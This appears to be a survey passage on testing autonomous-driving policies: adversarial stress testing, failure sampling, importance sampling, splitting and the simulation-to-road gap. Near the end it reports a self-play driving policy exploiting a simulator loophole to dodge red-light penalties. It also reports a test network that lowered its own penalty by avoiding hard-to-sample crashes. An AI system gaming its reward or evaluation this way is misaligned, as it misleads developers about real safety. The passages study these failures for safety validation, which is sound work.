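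The car in this test followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) that ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. In one set-up, the pedestrian walked off the curb with little intervention from the adversary, and the car reacted too late. This was a real fault, which engineers could fix by making the car look beyond the curb. In the other two set-ups, the adversary steered a pedestrian towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collision.

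### Diffusion-based failure sampling

AST looks for the most likely failure, so it tends to return the same one again and again. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) aims for a representative sample of all failures, in which likelier ones appear more often. For a sequence of disturbances x that causes a failure, the target is

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P(failure)

and for every other sequence it is zero. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, approximate this distribution with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a finished example in many small steps. The procedure works as follows:

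1. Draw thousands of disturbance sequences from the ordinary probability model, run them, and record how close each came to failure, for instance the smallest distance between two vehicles.
2. Train the diffusion model to generate sequences that come within a requested distance of failure.
3. Request more dangerous sequences, run them and record what actually happened.
4. Tighten the threshold to the most dangerous 30% to 50% of the new runs, and retrain on the sequences gathered so far that are dangerous enough.
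5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five problems, including a car at an intersection, a simulated moon lander and an autopilot that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. To find the true mix of failures, they ran random tests until they had 1,000 failures for each problem, which took 2 billion runs for the lander. They then measured what share of these failures had a generated failure close by. DiFS covered 88% of them for the lander and 98% for the F-16. AST covered only 3% and 0.2%, even though 91% of its lander runs failed, compared with 67% for DiFS.

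### A commercial truck

Most of these experiments used simple driving models that crash fairly easily. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with Torc Robotics to try both methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. The system's planner selects paths using a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them, so it isn't a learned policy. But both methods need only a system's inputs and outputs, and would work the same way on a learned policy.

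In the test, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At each time step, the search adds an error to the position at which the truck perceives the nearest vehicle. In the probability model, errors are typically larger at longer range, with a lengthwise standard deviation of 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
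| Random errors | none | 2,000 | 0% |
| AST | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% |

The random test took 26 hours and produced no collisions. By the rule of three, that puts the truck's collision probability below 0.15% for this manoeuvre and these errors. The same kind of test made the IDM crash in 40.1% of runs, so the test was not too easy. The table makes AST look slightly better than it was, because it omits the 4,500 runs Warner and colleagues first used to try 15 combinations of settings, with 300 runs each.

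AST caused about 280 collisions and DiFS caused nine, but AST's collisions involved much less likely errors. The average log-probability was −2,870 for AST's collisions and −1,491 for those from DiFS. If the sequences were about equally long, a typical AST collision was less likely than a typical DiFS collision by a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰⁰. The smaller set from DiFS is therefore more useful to an engineer who wants to know what might actually happen.

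Warner and colleagues did not measure real sensor errors. They treat their probability model as an upper limit and argue that any sensor within the limit should be at least as safe. This may hold for the size of the errors but not for their timing. The model draws each error independently, whereas a real perception system could misplace a vehicle in the same direction for several seconds. Each error might be within the limit even though the whole sequence is practically impossible under the model.

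Warner and colleagues summarised 300 failed runs from AST using principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for a few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Each run and each pattern is a list of position errors over time. The largest values came just before the collision, which shows when the truck was most sensitive to errors. They sorted the patterns into three groups and turned each group back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried.

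However, the patterns partly reflect how the adversary behaves. The collision required a leftward error, but AST first added rightward errors that served no purpose. The sideways errors were similar in all the failures, while the lengthwise errors varied so much that three patterns explained only 40% of their variance. Warner and colleagues conclude that lengthwise errors matter more, but the opposite seems at least as plausible, because an error that has to be nearly the same every time is probably the one that causes the collision.

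### Learned traffic and generated worlds

Testers can also change how other road users behave. The crudest method steers other vehicles at the tested car, which real drivers rarely do. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the self-driving company Waabi and several universities, starts with a traffic model trained to imitate recorded driving. Such models mostly produce ordinary traffic because their training data is mostly ordinary, so the researchers collected about 500 dangerous scenes from real logs and added roughly ten times as many simulated cut-ins and hard stops. They trained a second network to shift an ordinary scene towards the dangerous ones. Shifting it only part of the way gives a milder hazard.

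Near misses occurred in 45.8% of the resulting scenes, compared with 22.9% for the ordinary traffic model and 30.2% for STRIVE, an adversarial method. Speeds and accelerations were slightly closer to those of real drivers than STRIVE's were, but jerk was further from them.

*World Engine* rebuilds each flagged recording as a three-dimensional scene, which the simulator can show from new camera positions, and uses a diffusion model to vary what the other road users do. One recording can yield hundreds of versions. In four-second tests of rare situations, the original policy avoided collisions and stayed on the road 73.7% of the time. Extra training on common recordings lowered this rate to 69.6%, while extra training in the rebuilt scenes raised it to 78.0%, and adding the varied traffic raised it further to 88.9%. The varied traffic also lowered the policy's progress score from 56.7 to 47.7,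 so some of the improvement may come from driving less far.

Generative world models create the whole scene, including the sensor data. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to generate camera images and matching data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Engineers can change the weather with a written prompt, rearrange the road or add other vehicles. Genie 3 was trained on a wide range of videos, so it can generate scenes unlike any that Waymo's cars have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way. Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) generates driving video for several cameras at once, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that its successor, GAIA-3, can produce "what-if" versions of dangerous situations.

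Waymo's announcement shows what its model can generate but not how often the company's driving policy failed in these scenes. Someone also has to think of each unusual scene, such as the one with the elephant. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses language models to come up with scenarios, though in a much simpler simulated world. One model writes CARLA scenarios by choosing positions and speeds for the vehicles around the tested car. When the collision rate stops rising, a stronger model suggests a new direction. On average, 90.8% of the scenarios ended in a collision.

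### Could the failure happen, and could a driver have avoided it?

A collision in a generated scenario may reflect a flaw in the scenario more than a flaw in the policy. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) shows earlier generators producing vehicles that leave the map or fail to respond to the tested car. Penalising unlikely behaviour helps only if the probability model is accurate. In the crosswalk test, the model pedestrian is just as likely to keep walking when a car is coming as when the road is empty, so the adversary is not penalised for making a pedestrian ignore an approaching car.

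Even a plausible crash may have been impossible to avoid. Warner and colleagues checked this by calculating how hard the truck would have had to brake. For a vehicle ahead at constant speed, the formula is

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 · gap)

The researchers called a collision unavoidable if the deceleration needed to prevent it exceeded 7 m/s², about the truck's limit. Four of the nine DiFS collisions met that definition. But the required deceleration always rises steeply just before an impact. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it passes 7 m/s² when the gap shrinks to 7.1 metres, even if the driver has ignored the hazard for the previous five seconds. In the truck test, it passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, about two seconds after the time to collision had dropped below 1.5 seconds. Some of the four collisions might therefore have been avoidable if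 the truck had braked sooner.

Ghazal and colleagues call a crash avoidable if, at any point in the two seconds before it, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop, assuming it could brake at 6.5 m/s². With CARLA's built-in driver, 39.8% of collisions were avoidable in one set-up and 80.3% in another that used a different speed policy for the tested car. The rule allows no reaction time, and Ghazal and colleagues say they chose its thresholds themselves rather than taking them from a standard.

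A more direct way to check whether a crash was avoidable is to rerun the scenario with a different driver. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) does this for each generated scenario, using an expert controller in the tested car. If the expert gets through, the crash was avoidable, but an expert crash doesn't prove the opposite, because a better driver might have avoided it. *SaFeR* (2026) instead trains a network to estimate which situations still have a safe way out, and restricts its scenarios to those.

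Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, searched for collisions for which the car was responsible. They gave the adversary full reward only for collisions in which the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal set of rules for keeping a safe distance and responding to danger. In most of the collisions the adversary found, the car was responding improperly for more than a quarter of the run. This criterion removes cases such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a passing car. It may also remove useful cases, because a car can follow every rule and still hit someone a careful driver would have slowed down for.

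### Many failures, one fault

A long list of failures may describe a single problem. Corso and colleagues ran ordinary AST on a scene with two cars and two pedestrians and asked for 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian moved into a car that had already stopped. When they rewarded the adversary for finding failures with different paths, 15 of the 25 were still of this kind. In four of the others the front car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the rear car followed too closely.

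Failures reached by different paths can still have the same cause. Ghazal and colleagues report about 400 distinct clusters of failures per search, but they measure diversity by comparing the scripted positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles. If the tested car never yielded to traffic merging from the left, hundreds of different scripts could reveal that one fault. Engineers can learn more by fixing one failure and rerunning the rest, since failures that disappear together probably had the same cause.

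### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the result depends on what the search could try. The truck's adversary could only shift the perceived position of one vehicle, so it could not have revealed a failure to notice pedestrians. The result also depends on the algorithm's settings. With two of the four learning rates that Warner and colleagues tried, 96% of the runs ended in a collision, and with the other two only 3% did. A tester who used only the latter two rates and did fewer runs could have seen no collisions. A directed search also cannot support a bound like the random test's 0.15%, which relies on runs drawn from a stated distribution.

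Failure figures such as the truck's 94.6% under AST and 3.1% under DiFS measure how well each search concentrates on failures, so they aren't crash rates either.

Comparing policies by how quickly an adversary defeats them has a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues point out that the time to the first collision can depend on the training algorithm as much as on the policy. They suggest training the surrounding traffic to drive as aggressively as possible without causing a crash, because a safer policy should tolerate more aggression. In their test, the car in front learned to brake harder when the car behind kept a minimum gap of 20 metres than when it kept 10. The method can rank two policies, but it doesn't measure how often either would crash.

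DiFS comes closer, because it tries to produce failures in their true proportions. Even a perfect sample would show only which failures are most common. The method never has to calculate the overall probability, P(failure), which is the denominator in its target formula. To calculate it, a tester has to know how much more often the search tried each sequence than it would occur naturally, and reweight the results accordingly.

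## Estimating the probability of a rare crash

Importance sampling is the standard way to turn the results of a deliberately dangerous test into an ordinary crash rate.

Suppose a policy crashes only when the car ahead brakes hard. The car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary drives, and the policy crashes in 1% of those, so its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half of all test drives, which is 500 times as often as normal. The policy then crashes in 1 of every 200 test drives. If the tester counts each crash as 1/500 of a crash, the estimated crash rate is 1/200 × 1/500, or 1 in 100,000, which equals the true rate.

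### The estimator and its weights

Let p(x) be the probability of a situation x in ordinary driving and q(x) its probability in the test. Let c(x) be 1 if the policy crashes in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability P is a sum over all situations:

P = Σ p(x) · c(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · c(x)

The new sum is the average value of [p(x)/q(x)] · c(x) when the situations come from the test distribution. The tester can therefore draw n situations from q, run them and calculate

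estimate = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)/n, with w = p(x)/q(x)

The ratio w is the weight. For continuous quantities such as speed, p and q are densities and an integral replaces the sum.

The estimate is unbiased as long as q(x) is above zero for every situation in which an ordinary drive could end in a crash. Unbiased means that the estimate's average over many repetitions of the test equals P. If the test can never produce some kind of crash, the sum leaves out that kind.

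Importance sampling can save an enormous number of runs. Take a policy with a true crash rate of 1 in 100,000 and a test distribution in which one run in ten ends in a crash. If every crash has the same weight, that weight must be 0.0001, because 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001. The only uncertainty is then in the number of crashes, so the relative error is

relative error = √((1 − 0.1)/(0.1 · n))

This reaches 10% after 900 runs. Plain testing, in which every run comes from the ordinary distribution, would take about 10 million.

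The weights usually vary, so the test needs more runs. The best test distribution would contain only crashes, in their natural proportions. Then every weight would equal P, and a single run would give the exact answer. But a tester can't build that distribution without already knowing P, so practical methods only approximate it.

The weights are harder to control on long drives, because the weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios for all the random choices the traffic agents make. If a test distribution shifted each of 200 choices so that its ratio was either 0.9 or 1.1, the weights could range from less than a billionth to almost 200 million, and a handful of runs would then determine the result.

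### Learning from a policy's earlier versions

To build a good test distribution, a tester needs some idea of where the policy fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a network to predict the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions. A finished policy fails too rarely to provide much data for this. One of their policies let a simulated humanoid fall only once in 110,000 episodes, after 300,000 episodes of training. To get more failures without running extra episodes, they used those already recorded during training, when weaker versions of the policy failed more often. The network also received the stage of training as an input.

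The driving task used TORCS, a racing simulator. The starting conditions were the shape of a randomly generated track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. To find a failure, the program drew many tracks, ran the policy on the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeated this until the car crashed. Across five trained policies, this search took a median of 5 episodes to find a crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The search took 1.1 minutes of computing time, plus five minutes to train the predictor, while random testing took 2.7 hours. On the humanoid task, the median was 33 episodes for the search and 110,000 for random testing.

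Estimating the failure probability takes more care than finding one failure. If f(x) is the predicted failure probability for starting conditions x, Uesato and colleagues choose starting conditions in proportion to p(x) · √f(x). The square root is there because the starting conditions don't fully determine what happens: the policy and the simulator add randomness of their own. The variance of the estimate then depends on

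Σ p(x)² · f(x)/q(x)

and this sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x). A track with a 1% chance of failure is 100 times as dangerous as one with a 0.01% chance, but the test should make it only ten times as common relative to the safer track. The procedure is short:

1. Draw starting conditions from the ordinary distribution.
2. Keep them with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again. This step uses only the predictor, so it takes almost no computation.
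3. Run the episode. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
4. At the end, divide the total by the number of episodes and multiply by the average of √f(x) over a large ordinary sample.

The researchers measured how many runs it took to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability with 95% confidence. On the driving task, their method took 750 runs, compared with 11,000 for plain testing. On the humanoid task, it took 15,000, compared with 510,000. A factor of three is a loose standard, which plain testing meets once it has run long enough to expect about five failures. On the driving task, the advantage over plain testing was about 200-fold for finding a failure but only 15-fold for estimating the probability, because an estimate has to account for all failures and not just the easiest one to find.

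They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in its training. In random testing, 36 never failed, so anyone who wanted the most reliable version would have had to pick one of those at random. The version that the predictor-guided test selected was more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that strong and weak versions of a policy fail in similar situations. The predictor doesn't have to get the overall failure rate right, because multiplying all its predictions by the same number leaves the test distribution unchanged. But Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the finished policy fails in ways unrelated to its earlier failures.

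One of their results is a reason for caution. They also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, but one of the five humanoid policies had learned to handle all of them, although it still failed from other positions. The predictor still worked for this policy by generalising from old failures to similar new ones. Relying on such similarity seems reasonable for a car on a winding track, but less so for a policy that has learned to avoid ordinary crashes and now fails only when it encounters an overturned truck.

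As a safeguard, they suggest running a plain test alongside and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the work, but it can't help with failures too rare for the plain test to find.

### The cross-entropy method

Someone testing another company's vehicle won't have records of its earlier versions. The tester can instead start with ordinary traffic and make it more dangerous in stages, guided by how the vehicle responds. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues did this with the cross-entropy method in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They simulated six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. A network trained to imitate recorded traffic drove the surrounding cars. The ordinary distribution covered the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, as well as 404 parameters of the network, so the drivers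 differed slightly from run to run.

They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision (TTC) fell below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current test distribution, which at first is the ordinary one.
2. Find the worst 1% of the batch by TTC, even if none of those runs reaches the threshold.
3. Shift the test distribution towards these runs, giving more influence to those with larger weights.
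4. Repeat this for a set number of rounds, and keep the distribution whose worst runs were the most dangerous.
5. Draw a fresh set of runs from that distribution and apply the importance sampling estimator.

The name comes from step 3, which reduces a measure of the mismatch between the test distribution and an ideal distribution containing only dangerous runs. In the resulting traffic, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it started about 20% faster. O'Kelly and colleagues limited how far the test distribution could move, to keep the drivers realistic and the weights manageable.

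The test produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling, a modest gain. For a policy that drove mainly from lidar, the test used 100,000 runs to estimate the probability of a TTC below 0.14 seconds, with a relative error of 45%. Plain sampling with the same number of runs had an error of 71%. The 100,000 runs do not include the 500,000 used to learn the test distribution.

For a policy that drove from camera images, the method's estimates were lower than those from plain testing at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the method gave 19 dangerous runs per 100,000 and plain testing gave 43, with standard errors of 3 and 9. The thresholds share many runs, so the four results aren't independent, and chance could explain the gap. But the method's estimates would also be too low if the learned distribution rarely produced some kinds of dangerous run.

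### A ladder of less severe events

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used a different staged method to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system for highways. OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads by then. It uses learned networks for perception and a conventional planner, but they treated the whole system as a black box.

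Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, relies on the fact that a very dangerous run is also a moderately dangerous one. A run in which the TTC falls below 0.1 seconds must also have passed 1 second and 0.5 seconds, so

P(TTC < 0.1) = P(TTC < 1) · P(TTC < 0.5, given TTC < 1) · P(TTC < 0.1, given TTC < 0.5)

None of the factors has to be small. Four steps with a probability of 10% each lead to an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a few hundred runs are enough to measure each step roughly. The program chooses the thresholds as it goes:

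1. Run several hundred ordinary drives and rank them by their lowest TTC.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the drives falls below. Discard the other drives and replace them with copies of the more dangerous ones.
3. Make small random changes to each copy's weather, speeds or traffic. Accept a change only if the drive stays below the threshold, using a rule that keeps situations in their natural proportions.
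4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with lower thresholds until the threshold reaches 0.1 seconds, then multiply the shares together.

Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, explain that larger steps reduce the number of stages but require more runs at each one. They cite earlier advice to keep the worst 10% to 30% of runs at each stage.

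In ideal conditions, the relative variance grows with the logarithm of 1/P rather than with 1/P. If the failure rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, the number of stages doubles and the total work for a given precision roughly quadruples, while a plain test would need 10,000 times as many runs.

OpenPilot's time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds in about one in 10,000 ten-second drives, or once every 1,250 miles at the speeds in the test. This definition includes some extremely close misses as well as crashes. Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten, although plain testing did better for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the failures and used it as a test distribution for importance sampling. That reduced the variance by a factor of about 100, even counting the runs used to find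 the failures.

Many of the failures happened in rain or when the sun shone straight into the camera. In one, glare made the perception system very uncertain about the position of the car ahead. The system passed this uncertainty on correctly, but the planner handled it poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either component separately would not have revealed the problem.

The figure of 1,250 miles may be too pessimistic, because most cars with OpenPilot had radar and the simulator didn't. The method can also overlook failures, because every later run descends from the few hundred drives in the first batch, and small changes may never turn one kind of dangerous situation into a completely different one.

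### Dense reinforcement learning

In a longer drive, there are many moments when another car could do something dangerous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to choose at which of those moments the other car should do so.

In the ordinary simulation, each surrounding car picks one of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations) every tenth of a second, with probabilities that come from recorded human driving. In the accelerated test, the cars behave the same way except in the rare moments when a crash could follow within about a second. A separate calculation then picks out the most critical car and its most dangerous manoeuvre, and the network sets the probability of that manoeuvre, ε. The car's other manoeuvres share the remaining 1 − ε in their ordinary proportions.

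This limits how much the weights vary, because every unaltered choice multiplies a drive's weight by 1. Suppose a car would naturally cut in with probability 0.001 at some moment, and the network raises this to 0.5. If the car cuts in, the drive's weight is multiplied by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If it doesn't, the weight is multiplied by 0.999/0.5, or about 2.

#### Which states the training drops

The curse of rarity makes such a network hard to train, so Feng and colleagues leave out most of the data. They call a state uncritical if no manoeuvre by the surrounding cars would change the tested car's chance of crashing. In practice, they identify these states with the same one-second calculation. They delete them from the training data and connect each critical state directly to the next, so the result of a crash passes back only through states that could have contributed to it.

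On 400-metre drives along a two-lane highway, keeping only the critical states removed 99.8% of time steps and 95.7% of the drives entirely. In a simpler experiment, the network's only task was to cause crashes. It learned to do so when trained on the critical states, but made no progress when trained on all the data.

In the estimation task, a drive without a crash receives a reward of zero, and a drive with a crash receives a penalty that grows with its weight. A large weight means that the crash is rarer in the test than in ordinary driving, which makes the estimate noisy. Reducing the penalty therefore reduces the variance of the estimate.

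Under this reward, a network that collects its own training data can avoid the penalty for a hard-to-sample crash by never causing that crash. A version trained this way underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues prevented this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that chooses the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time, whatever the network has learned.

Dropping states affects only the training, so it doesn't bias the estimate. In the test, every drive runs in full and keeps its complete weight. The network must also keep ε between 0.001 and 0.999, so it can make a natural manoeuvre rare but not impossible.

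#### The reported speed-ups

The following figures are the numbers of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Plain runs | Accelerated runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
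| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the accelerated traffic raised the crash rate 20,000-fold, from 1 in 6.3 million drives to 1 in 310. Because the weights varied, the accelerated test needed about 290 crashes to reach the precision that plain testing reaches with 30, so the speed-up was only about 2,000-fold.

Feng and colleagues checked this case against 234 million plain drives, and the crash rates agreed. At the measured rate, those drives contained only about 37 crashes. The comparison is good evidence against a large error, but it couldn't have shown whether the estimate missed a type of crash that made up a tenth of the total.

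The speed-ups of 100,000 or more come only from the test tracks, where a real car drove on an empty track and received the positions of virtual cars by radio. For these tests, the researchers replaced their traffic model with a simpler one to reduce the number of laps. Nobody could drive 25 million laps for comparison, so the figure for plain testing has to be calculated. The thousandfold speed-up in simulation has much better support. None of these figures includes the simulated driving used to train the network, though the trained traffic also worked on a second driving model without retraining.

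### When the test misses a type of crash

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of a test, but a developer usually runs the test once. Suppose a policy crashes once in 100,000 drives, with half of its crashes at merges and half at crosswalks. The test distribution produces a merge crash in one in ten runs but a crosswalk crash in one in a million.

After 900 runs, the tester will have seen about 90 merge crashes, each with a weight of 0.00005. The estimate is 1 in 200,000, half the true rate, with a calculated error of 10%. There is a 0.09% chance that the test also includes a crosswalk crash, which would have a weight of 5 and raise the estimate to more than 500 times the true rate. Averaged over all possible tests, these rare overestimates cancel the usual underestimate, so the method is still unbiased. But 99.9% of testers would get an estimate that was too low,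 and they couldn't tell from the calculated error.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows this kind of failure in a driving simulation. The tested car was overtaking two slower vehicles, and the nearer one could pull out in front of it. The method predicted crashes using a stand-in for the tested car, then used those predictions to choose which manoeuvres to make more common. When the stand-in was more cautious than the tested car, the test left out situations in which only the tested car would crash, and the estimate did not converge to the true crash rate.

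Averaging over a normal, an aggressive and a cautious stand-in fixed this for all three tested policies. The test was then 27 to 36 times as fast as plain testing, or 43 to 46 times as fast when Yang and colleagues adjusted the mix of stand-ins to each policy.

Repeating a test doesn't necessarily expose the error. In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (2025), Gao and Karniadakis used a small mathematical problem with a known answer. It has two random inputs, u₁ and u₂, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The system fails if u₂ is above a curved boundary, or if

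u₁ · u₂ ≥ z²/2

The product is large when both inputs are strongly positive or both are strongly negative, so there are three failure regions in total. Raising z makes failures rarer. The researchers ran an improved cross-entropy method 50 times for each value of z, and did the same with their own method. In this table, the error is the difference between the average estimate and the true probability, and the spread is the standard deviation of the 50 estimates, relative to their average:

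| z | Older method, error | Older method, spread | New method, error | New method, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2% | 61% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 3.5 | 15% | 32% | 1% | 6% |
| 4.0 | 23% | 18% | 4% | 10% |
| 4.5 | 24% | 7% | 8% | 15% |

As failures became rarer, the older method's estimates became less accurate but agreed with each other more closely. At z = 4.5 the repeats agreed because they all missed the same failures, those in the third region. Their spread was 7%, so a tester would have had no reason to suspect an error of 24%. Making the test distribution more flexible, with six components instead of three, raised the error to 31%.

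The new method starts with a distribution that produces extreme values much more often and gradually narrows it. This makes the method more likely to find the third region before the search settles elsewhere.

Methods can miss failure regions even when failures are less rare. Helal and Elvira used the same test problem with a failure probability of about 1 in 290. One older method, which moves a single test distribution towards the best sample so far, had a typical error of 84% with 50 runs per stage and 73% with 200. If the error had been purely random, four times as many runs should have halved it. But the test distribution was settling on one region and missing the others, so most of the extra runs measured the same failures again. Helal and Elvira's own method, which keeps six test distributions spread over the regions, had errors of about 10% and 3%.

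### Bounds that allow for unseen crashes

A common precaution is to draw some of the test runs from the ordinary distribution. If a share α of the runs comes from the dangerous distribution and the rest are ordinary, no weight can be larger than

W = 1/(1 − α)

With half of the runs ordinary, the largest possible weight is 2. This cap limits how much an unseen crash could add to the estimate, so we can calculate a guaranteed upper bound. The missing crosswalk crashes are still hard to find. In a test of 900 runs, the 450 ordinary ones would have only a 0.2% chance of including one. By the rule of three, it would take 600,000 ordinary runs without a crosswalk crash to show that such crashes were rarer than 1 in 200,000.

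Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived one. With probability at least 1 − β,

P ≤ estimate + √(2V · ln(2/β)/n) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

Here V is the variance of the weighted outcomes in the test, and β is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. The bound holds for any number of runs, whereas an ordinary error bar is an approximation that works well only in large samples. The middle term is similar to an ordinary error bar and depends on the crashes that occurred in the test. The last term remains even if no crashes, or only one kind, occurred.

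That last term can be very large. With 900 runs, half of them ordinary, and β at 5%, it is 1.9%. So a test whose error bar suggested a precision of about 10% would guarantee only that the policy crashed in fewer than about 1 in 50 drives, when the true rate was 1 in 100,000.

Lowering the bound to 2 in 100,000 would take about 1.7 million runs with importance sampling, but typically only about 600,000 with plain testing of the same policy. Importance sampling needs fewer runs only when the tester wants a very precise bound, because the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the error of a plain test shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Getting within 1% of the true rate would take about 190 million runs with this bound and 2.7 billion with plain testing.

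A sharper formula might reduce these numbers somewhat, but it couldn't remove the underlying difficulty that only the ordinary runs can reveal a crash that the dangerous distribution never produces.

The bound also requires that the tester can calculate the probability of each situation under both distributions, and that the runs are independent draws from a fixed test distribution. The traffic in dense reinforcement learning meets the first requirement, since the simulator sets the probability of every manoeuvre. But its weights can reach about 1,000 for a single altered choice, so the bound would be weak unless the tester added ordinary runs. Splitting doesn't produce independent runs, because many of them continue from the same earlier drive. Like every estimate of this kind, the bound applies to the simulated traffic, which may differ from real traffic.

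Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a car braking behind another car, with a failure probability of 0.85%, and on a simulated quadrotor drone, with a failure probability of about 1.37%. For the drone, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for a plain test of the same size. Both failure probabilities are about a thousand times the crash rate of 1 in 100,000 in the example.

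## Whether a simulated result holds on the road

In simulation, the Gigaflow policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with human crash rates. If the figures are taken at face value, the policy drives about 120 times as far between incidents as human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco drive between crashes.

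But the policy drove among copies of itself, whereas the ride-hail drivers shared the road with other people. For this test, the developers set every copy to put safety first, which removed the reckless drivers present in training. They also reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and let the policy choose its actions more often. The simulator supplied the positions and speeds of nearby road users, so the policy did not have to detect pedestrians in camera images. The policy's average speed works out to about 20 km/h.

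The same policy had five avoidable at-fault collisions in 98 hours of driving among the rule-based cars in Waymax, or about one every 20 hours. That is nearly 8,000 times as often as one every 17.5 years. Five collisions give only a rough rate, and the traffic in Waymo's recordings is probably busier than usual. Still, the difference is so large that the 17.5-year figure can only describe how the policy drives in one kind of simulated traffic.

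The reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and what would happen on the road, has several parts:

- Other road users may not behave as people do.
- Sensor data may be cleaner than a real camera's, or the simulator may leave it out.
- The simulated car may grip, brake or turn differently from a real one.
- Exposure may be wrong, so that a dangerous situation comes up too often or too rarely.
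- The simulator's rules may have loopholes that a policy learns to exploit.

### Rebuilding Gigaflow for a real city

Sisask and colleagues want to put a self-play policy into a real car in Tartu, Estonia. As a step towards that, they followed Gigaflow's approach but trained on a detailed map of the city, with 436 km of lanes. They tried two network designs: a Transformer, the design behind most language models, and a simpler one, Deep Sets. On three sets of CARLA routes, both had driving scores far below Gigaflow's:

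| CARLA routes | Gigaflow | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| LAV | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| Longest6 | 92 | 23 | 18 |

The two projects differed too much for this to be a fair test of the approach. Gigaflow was trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies were not trained on those maps at all. Gigaflow's network was also about ten times as large, and it learned from 9,500 years of simulated driving, compared with 630 years for the Deep Sets policy and 57 for the Transformer.

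The Tartu Transformer hit vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points by running red lights and stop signs and by failing to finish routes, so the low scores also don't mean that the Tartu policies crashed more.

The researchers watched 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 16% of them, the car used the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, the loophole described earlier. The rest occurred because the training rule differed from CARLA's. In training, a car lost points if any part of it touched a stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red.

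The training simulator didn't count either problem as a violation, so neither could lower the policy's return in training. More training would not have revealed them, and might have made the policy better at using the loophole. Gigaflow ran very few red lights under rules that seem similar, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why.

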